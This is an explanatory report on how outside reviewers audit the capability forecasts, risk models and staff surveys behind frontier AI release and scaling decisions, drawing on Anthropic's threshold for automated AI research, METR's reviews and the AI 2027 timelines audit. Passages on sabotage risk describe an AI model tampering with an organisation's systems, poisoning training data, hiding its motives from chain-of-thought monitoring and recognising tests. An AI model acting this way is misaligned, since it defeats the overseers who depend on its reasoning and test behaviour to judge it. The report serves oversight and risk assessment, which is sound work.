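# Auditing the capability forecasts and risk models behind AI release and scaling decisions

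## What developers model before a release, and where the result enters the decision

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems have written policies that tie some of their decisions to what their models can do. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its models have reached a threshold.

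For a while, developers could base that judgement on tests. If a model failed enough of the tasks it was set, the developer concluded that the dangerous ability was still some way off. By 2026 Anthropic was relying much more on inference, using a trend fitted to benchmark scores, a staff survey, an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and a chain of claims about how a catastrophe might happen. Outside reviewers have begun to check such inferences by asking which assumptions the conclusion depends on, how much it changes when an assumption changes, and who chose the assumption and when.

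### Scores, forecasts and risk models

An evaluation produces a measured score on a defined task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model the company announced in April 2026, reports many evaluations. One tested how well the model could predict the function of biological sequences and design improved ones. Anthropic compared the model's results with those of top performers in the US labour market, and they nearly matched those of the leading experts.

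A capability forecast is an inference from measurements about what a model can do now or will be able to do by some date. Experts who probed Mythos Preview found it strong at drawing together published research but weak at coming up with novel approaches. Anthropic inferred that the model would help the makers of a new biological weapon less than constant access to a world-leading specialist would, though nobody measured this directly. Forecasts about models that do not exist yet are even harder to check.

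A risk model is used to estimate expected harm, based on capabilities, safeguards and threats. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes one for sabotage, in which an AI system working inside a powerful organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, has no dangerous coherent goals and is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this. The company then takes its monitoring and security controls into account, assesses eight pathways to harm, including poisoning the training data of future models, and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

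In the arithmetic behind the assessment, sabotage that raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, from *p* to 1.5*p*, would add half of that catastrophe's expected harm. But Anthropic states the final risk level only as "very low", without a probability, so a reader cannot tell how much it would change if one of the claims failed.

### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI research depends on inference more than the others do. Anthropic worries that AI systems that do the work of improving AI could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold.

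One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

The other is a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, which Anthropic must "observe or expect". It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

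The doubling has two baselines: the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three model generations. The pace has to be double both, so in effect it has to be double the larger:

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*r* expected, *r* fastest)

In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress may not rise in proportion to research inputs.

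The July revision also settled how the threshold applies when AI tools only prevent a slowdown, a case that had caused trouble. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without the tools but stays at the old pace with them, AI has doubled progress relative to what would otherwise have happened. The threshold is still not met, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at a growing rate, but concedes that this has been hard to operationalise.

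To judge whether the doubled-pace condition is met, Anthropic needs a way to measure aggregate capability, an estimate of what progress would have been without AI assistance, a judgment about what caused the difference, and a forecast of the trend, so no test score can settle the question. The standards of proof are also uneven, because a doubling is a high bar while the attribution to automation need only be plausible.

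### When the tests stop ruling things out

Earlier determinations rested on rule-out arguments, which aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability so that the developer can set the related risk aside for now. For AI research, the argument is roughly that any model able to replace Anthropic's researchers could complete a certain task, so a model that fails the task cannot replace them. Completing the task is weak evidence that a model could replace them, since each task is far easier than the whole job, but it means the developer can no longer use that task to rule out the capability.

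Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning that its scores are so high that those tests no longer show a shortfall. The company had to rely on evidence it described as weaker: performance trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and reports from staff who use the model, which are subjective. It also admitted that it had found oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

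In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. By August, the best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, according to a security blogger's reading in the ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger writes that Anthropic's rating for this risk "stays" at low, but the February report's summary table lists it as "very low", so the rating seems to have gone up a step.

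In April, Anthropic had to rely on argument to decide whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold. The model's gains over earlier models were above the previous trend, which appeared to count towards crossing it. Anthropic concluded that the gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research and that the model did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any prior model. The attribution is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the conclusion would change if it were false. If AI assistance had produced the gains, Anthropic would have needed a different argument, presumably about their size.

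### One determination from start to finish

Under the policy, Anthropic's specialists assess the evidence and draft a risk report, a published document that argues that catastrophic risk is at a stated level. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The report needs their approval only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already pose.

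According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but now believed that its own models were a key reason the faster trend was continuing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted text and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

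The company's own figures differed from the threshold by 0.03, but nobody can measure this quantity to two decimal places. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with the policy text and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

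Anthropic's own position changed within days. In a filing for its stock-market listing at the start of November, it said that it might imminently meet the threshold; UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays TechCrunch's account of that version. On 10 November, according to Zinner, an amended filing announced that Anthropic had determined the threshold to be met, on the strength of expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than of anything observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this particular model did not meet it, with the caveat that the assessment was uncertain. (Zinner's piece is a newsletter with a bot as co-author, though it quotes the filing directly.)

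The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "expect" a doubling. This is reasonable, since benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But the determination now rests on a forecast that outsiders cannot examine. The filing identifies neither the models Anthropic has in mind nor the acceleration it expects from them.

The determination has fairly modest consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI-development work that AI systems will search for trouble, systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, and risk reports open to outside review. The plans also include internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than participants in its bug bounty programme do. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed its goal for this testing, which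 covered chemical and biological weapons safeguards, on 6 October, before it made the determination. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, which the policy classes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Nothing in that list stops a training run. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the pledge to stop training at a threshold unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. Anthropic must still delay in some cases, for instance if it has or will imminently have a model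 over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Whether crossing the threshold leads to a delay therefore also depends on what Anthropic infers about its competitors.

### Comparable inferences at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

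OpenAI, like Anthropic, has set thresholds that no single test can settle. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement, though the wording may have changed since. A model reached "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, equalled giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The time measure implies a fivefold increase in pace, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, although the baselines differ. OpenAI required safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical.

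The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one capability level at AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates. It gave no figure for "substantially", so the company has considerable discretion in deciding whether that level has been reached. Another level was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

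OpenAI publishes its findings mainly in system cards, and Google DeepMind in model cards and related reports. Anthropic also publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months. Its public record has the least detail on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

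### Release decisions and scaling decisions

A release decision determines who may use a finished model, while a scaling decision determines whether to train the next one and how far existing models may help build it. The same forecast can inform both decisions, but the consequences of an error differ.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave a small group of partners access for defensive work. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. By then, the company's own staff had been using an early version for six weeks, since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review. The danger from automated research lies in that internal use, and restricting customer access does little to reduce it.

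If a developer wrongly judges a model safe to release, it puts a dangerous tool in the hands of strangers. It can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw access, unless someone has stolen the model or the harm is already done. If it wrongly judges the model too dangerous to release, it loses revenue, and users, including people who defend computer networks, go without the model. Wrongly judging it safe to scale is harder to undo, because the model goes on to help build its successor and there is less time to notice the mistake. A false alarm about scaling delays the developer by weeks and may lose it a lead over competitors. Anthropic's policy also describes a harm to society, which is that the least careful developers set the pace if careful ones pause alone.

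Anthropic made both kinds of decision in the autumn of 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reported that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a 14-day wait before the company used any new frontier model to improve future ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. He also said the company had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. He called the delay proactive and did not attribute it to any incident. The delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, so it had some benefit even if the concern behind it was unfounded.

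How probable the danger must be to justify holding back depends on the losses from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the loss from a false reassurance and *A* the loss from a false alarm. Holding back has the lower expected loss when *pF* exceeds (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *F*). This is the switching value, the probability at which the decision would change. If the loss from a false reassurance is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the switching value is 10%. Researchers at METR and Anthropic who leaned towards "not yet" in July may well have been right, but a probability under one half can still be far above 10%. Anthropic's policy depends on whether the company determines that the threshold is met, and it specifies no probability at which to act.

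## How a reviewer tests assumptions and sensitivity

If a developer should hold back once the probability of danger passes 10%, a reviewer needs to know whether the developer's estimate would stay on the same side of 10% under other reasonable assumptions. The reviewer usually starts by rebuilding the argument, listing its assumptions, and finding the ones the conclusion depends on most. The reviewer then changes those assumptions singly and together to see where the decision would change, tries models with a different structure, and compares earlier forecasts with what happened. Most of these methods come from engineering, economics and environmental science, where modellers have debated them for decades.

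### Rebuilding the argument

Risk reports are long, and a claim in one chapter may depend on a claim in another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reduces Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4 to nine pathways to harm and three general claims: that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

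Laying out the claims like this shows that they depend on each other. Anthropic argued that a hidden motive would have been noticed, because hiding it would take complex planning that the model could not do. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be complex, since training could teach a model never to put the motive into words. That objection also weakens the claim about goals, because Anthropic's evidence for that claim came largely from behavioural tests, and a model might learn to recognise a test without any visible reasoning. One mistaken assumption could therefore undermine both claims. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

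Many assumptions are not stated in the report, so METR sent Anthropic a checklist of those it expected the conclusions to depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for mentioning deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not directly verify some other assumptions, including Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

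To find the assumptions a conclusion depends on most, a reviewer can grade each objection by its effect on the conclusion, as METR did. METR found no "critical" issues, meaning ones likely to affect the key conclusion. It found three "significant" issues, which added real uncertainty to a claim without affecting the conclusion, and nine minor ones. It also criticised Anthropic for not specifying which evidence its conclusion depended on, which a developer is much better placed to do than a reviewer. METR's grades are judgements because the argument contained few numbers. When a case does rest on numbers, a reviewer can change them and check how the conclusion changes.

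### Changing one input, then several

A simple forecast of when a model will reach some time horizon needs only three inputs:

days to threshold = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go. From a present horizon of 12 hours to a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, there are 3.8. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The threshold is then 338, 498 or 745 days away. (This is an illustration of the method and not a current forecast.)

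One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis changes a single input while holding the others fixed. Here, the choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by more than a year, while cutting the present horizon by 20%, to 9.6 hours, adds only 29 to 63 days. Even halving the horizon would add only one doubling to the wait, but underestimating the doubling time by 10% shortens the entire forecast wait by 10%.

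Suppose the developer will start building stronger safeguards now if it expects to reach the threshold within a year. The switching value for the doubling time is 365 / 3.8, or about 96 days. The decision therefore depends on whether the analyst starts the trend in 2023, which gives a doubling time of 131 days, or in 2024, which gives 89 days. At 131 days, the present horizon would have to be about 24 hours, twice the assumed value, to bring the threshold within the year. At 89 days, the forecast is 338 days, and the 20% cut in the present horizon moves it to 367, just past the limit. An input with little influence on the forecast date can still change the decision when the forecast is close to the limit, so a reviewer needs the switching values as well as the sensitivities.

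Varying one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs untried, and the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the possible values of ten inputs form a ten-dimensional cube with the modeller's best guess at the centre, every one-at-a-time variation lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about 0.25% of the cube's volume. Global sensitivity analysis samples the whole cube by drawing all the inputs at random from their ranges, running the model many times, and working out how much of the variation in the output each input accounts for.

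The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output *Y* and an input *X* it is

*S* = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes *X* at one value, averages *Y* over the other inputs, and repeats this for each value of *X*. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of *Y*, is the share that *X* explains alone. In the example, suppose the three doubling times are equally likely, and so are present horizons of 9.6, 12 and 15 hours. The index is 0.95 for the doubling time and about 0.045 for the present horizon. The remaining half a per cent of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

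That remainder is tiny here, but in another model it can be all of the variance. Let *Y* be the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Knowing only one input does not change the average of *Y*, so both first-order indices are zero, even though the two inputs together determine *Y*. A companion measure, the total-effect index, includes interactions. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, once every input except *X* is known.

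Neither index can show the importance of an input that the modeller has fixed at a single value, because an input that never varies explains no variance. Both also depend on the ranges chosen, so an input given too narrow a range will seem to matter little. The standard calculation treats the inputs as independent and uses the same equations in every run, so it does not test the choice of equations. An index based on variance can also be very low for an input that determines whether the forecast falls inside the year, as the present horizon does above.

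### Other models, and the people who chose them

A specification curve tests the structure of a model as well as its inputs. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who study research methods in the social sciences, developed it for cases in which analysts can defend several ways of handling the same data. The analyst lists every specification that seems reasonable, runs them all, and plots the results from smallest to largest, with a chart underneath that shows which choices produced each one. For the example, the list might include a second type of curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That gives 12 specifications, with these results in days:

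| Doubling time at the start | 12 hours, constant doubling time | 9.6 hours, constant doubling time | 12 hours, shrinking doubling time | 9.6 hours, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 | 367 | 294 | 313 |
| 131 days | 498 | 540 | 432 | 461 |
| 196 days | 745 | 808 | 646 | 690 |

Three of the 12 results fall within a year, and all three use the 89-day doubling time. This share is not a 25% probability, because the specifications are not equally plausible and adding another slow variant would lower the share without adding evidence. The curve is useful because it shows what the developer could have reported, including results from specifications it didn't choose.

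Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable in a sensitivity analysis. In 2013, Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who has written much of the standard work on the subject, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. It applies to models that inform policy, and it examines the people and purposes behind a model as well as its equations. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and asks whether the modellers inflated or played down the uncertainty to suit a purpose, used mathematics mainly to impress, made their work clear enough for outsiders to follow, and looked for their own weak assumptions before publishing. The auditor also asks who framed the problem, since a model can give a precise answer to the wrong question. For example, even a flawless forecast of when an AI model will reach a horizon of 167 hours may reveal little about when AI systems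 can run a research programme.

A sensitivity audit of Anthropic's threshold for AI research would start with the timing. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in July 2026 and published an estimate just under the threshold in August. An auditor would ask who drafted the revision and whether they had seen a preliminary estimate. The timing alone is not evidence that anyone adjusted the definition or the estimate to fit the other.

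### An audit of public code: the AI 2027 timelines

The best-documented audit of an AI forecast examined the model behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group, which released the model and its code to explain why it found that year plausible. The model was not built by an AI developer or made for release decisions. It forecasts when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique. The AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

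The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in time horizons. In 45% of cases it assumes a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the present doubling time is *t* and each doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*t* × (1 − *dⁿ*) / (1 − *d*)

As *n* grows without limit, this approaches *t* / (1 − *d*). With the model's central values of *t* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around January 2029. This date does not depend on the present horizon, which titotal thought absurd.

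The forecast depends heavily on the form of the curve. Going from 15 minutes, the model's starting horizon, to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months on the superexponential curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead would add 13 years with the constant doubling time, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. (These figures leave out the model's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research.) When a reader made the same change in the actual simulation, titotal reported, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated runs used the slower curve.

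AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. It argues that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are, so a world with a much lower horizon would also have a longer doubling time, and the whole curve should shift to the right. This is a fair objection, because changing one input at a time can create a combination that the modeller considers impossible. But it makes the forecast depend even more on *t* and *d*, and there is little evidence for *d*. The authors say they spent little time comparing functions before they published. Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, later estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a present doubling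 time of 4.5 months, those values put the infinite horizon 64 and 15 months away, respectively. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fits the past poorly.

Past data cannot settle the form of the curve either. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and said its case for a superexponential curve was mainly conceptual. It argued that a system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that the skills needed for very long tasks carry over from one to the next. It conceded that its thinking was underdeveloped at publication, but it now believes it should have given the superexponential curve more than 45% weight.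 A reviewer who rejects the conceptual argument can reject the early dates without disputing any measurement.

The audit also found a clear mistake in the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capability advances because researchers use AI. The multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, giving a multiplier of 1.87. Titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. The multipliers for earlier years fell below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. Correcting the error moved the median forecast for the coder's arrival nine months later.

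All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the authors' own, moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and maintained that revisions of this size are normal in a young field. How much the corrections matter to a reader depends on the reader's switching value. Someone who would act at 10% should act on either figure, but the corrections reverse the decision for someone who would act at 40%.

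Titotal also caught a sensitivity test that was too narrow. The model's more complex method began with the date at which AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference. They had moved the ceiling by only 0.25 in each direction, which kept it well above the 1.5 that AI had to match. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. The authors have since added "within this range" to their claim. The fitted curve also did not feed into the simulation, so varying its ceiling did not test the forecast. Each forecaster had entered a date by hand, informed by the curve. The authors agreed that their write-up had been unclear about this, and a reviewer could have found it only by tracing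 the date through the code.

The AI Futures Project released a new model on 31 December 2025. It has no RE-Bench step, and its simulations start in 2012 so that anyone can compare them with the historical record.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Running a model backwards is a loose form of backtesting, in which a reviewer applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the output with what happened. It is loose because the model's parameters came from recent data. In a stricter version, the walk-forward test, the reviewer fits the model only to data from before a cut-off date, forecasts the next period, records the error, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. Each forecast must not use anything learned after its cut-off, but this is hard to ensure for the choice of curve, because anyone choosing one today has already seen the whole series. There are also few tests to run,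 since METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019 and leaves room for about six one-year forecasts that do not overlap.

AI Futures Project admits that it did not run a backcast before publishing and that one would have exposed the faulty multiplier. It still gives backcasts limited weight, because the time-horizon series is noisy and METR built it from three different benchmarks.

New data can also be ambiguous, because the implied trend depends on the start date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, could complete tasks of 26 minutes at an 80% success rate, against 15 minutes for the model at the start of the *AI 2027* forecast. That gain implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the old slow trend, if counted from the earlier model's release on 24 February, but a shorter one if counted from the forecast's publication on 1 April. AI Futures Project put the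 shorter doubling time at about four months, but its calculation allows only 3.2 months between two dates that are 4.2 months apart. The corrected figure is 5.3 months, which falls between the slow trend and the fast one.

The simplest backtest is to grade forecasts published in advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the group, to its credit, chose the overall average that makes its scenario look worse. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is graded. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace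 of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group had shown readers, which contained an error and did not come from the model.

They then used the grade to update the forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the error measured on benchmarks and revenue in 2025 also applies to the takeoff, which nobody has observed.

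Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a larger test, which graded 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly junior people with some experience in AI, recruited through a newsletter and social media.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; best human experts score above 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
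| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to "High" | 30% probability | Yes |

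The median forecaster predicted benchmark scores well and revenue badly, so accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at predicting consequences. The risk question is closer to what a release decision needs, but a single outcome cannot refute a 30% forecast. A reviewer needs dozens of a forecaster's 30% forecasts to check whether about three in ten come true. Some questions also become unanswerable. The survey asked about OpenAI's risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

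Epoch AI also split the forecasters by when they expected machines to outperform human workers at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results did not favor either group's view of the next decade. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean.

A long track record helps a reviewer a little. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But the same publication chose the questions and did the grading, and it is hard to judge whether 48% is good without a measure of how difficult the questions were.

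Backtesting is most useful when it identifies which input failed. Some years before *AI 2027*, Cotra built an elaborate model of when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander later compared its inputs with what happened, in a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. By his account, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but was far out on algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold gain instead of a less than fourfold one. Her estimate of algorithmic progress had come mainly from one paper about one fairly easy task, and she had flagged it as the input she was least sure of. A reviewer could have found this weak point in advance by calculating a switching value, in this case the rate of algorithmic progress needed to bring the date forward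 by a decade.

None of this works for events that have never happened. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known set of predictions that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. Some can already be marked right or wrong, and one that failed was that American companies would have a lasting lead through secret algorithms. But the prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still "Open", and the intelligence explosion is "Pending". A developer deciding whether to scale most needs to know about those two. AI Futures Project publishes intermediate predictions partly so that it can adjust before the main event arrives. Checking them tests the early part of a forecast, but not the step from a benchmark score to a takeoff or a catastrophe.

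Even a long record without a catastrophe provides very little evidence for choosing between risk models. Suppose one risk model gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another gives 1%. Three years without a catastrophe are only 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. That ratio would reach ten only after about 250 such years, assuming the risk stayed constant. Developers also limit the evidence when they rightly withhold an AI model that they forecast to be dangerous, because nobody then finds out what it would have done.

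## Staff surveys and expert judgement as inputs

By early 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for automated research, so the company turned to its own staff. They use each new model before the public does and see strengths and weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But they also share an employer, a set of tools and many assumptions, so a reviewer has to work out how much evidence their answers provide, and whether the way the company worded the questions and counted the answers could have changed the result.

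### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February case that its models could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore asked the 16 staff whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher (an "L4" in the company's job grades) within three months, assuming improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software that runs a model through long tasks. The company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. According to the risk report, none believed the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage an ambiguous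 week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR obtained the questionnaire and some details of how Anthropic had handled the answers. In May 2026 it published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in two versions, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. One version covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) recommends the first version.

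Five of the 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the 11 whose answers implied low risk. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a no and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR more accurately reported that, after follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

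Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only on unwelcome answers can also be a sign of tuning, whatever the intention.

The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is a tier on Anthropic's scale of safety levels, and staff read in the first lines that their answers were a main input on ruling that tier "out or in". METR did not think stating this purpose was improper, but thought it might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the tier out. The heading of the table with the crucial question described a search for capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents saw the expected answer before choosing their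 own. The questionnaire also specified "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the risk report left out the word "modest". This slightly overstated the result, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may think that large ones would be.

The coarse scale was a more serious problem. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as those who put it at 45%. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, the survey would still have been unanimous. A developer that ought to act at 10%, as in the earlier example, learns almost nothing from that answer.

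### METR's grades and its verdict

METR graded five claims in Anthropic's argument. The updated version has these grades:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
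| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |

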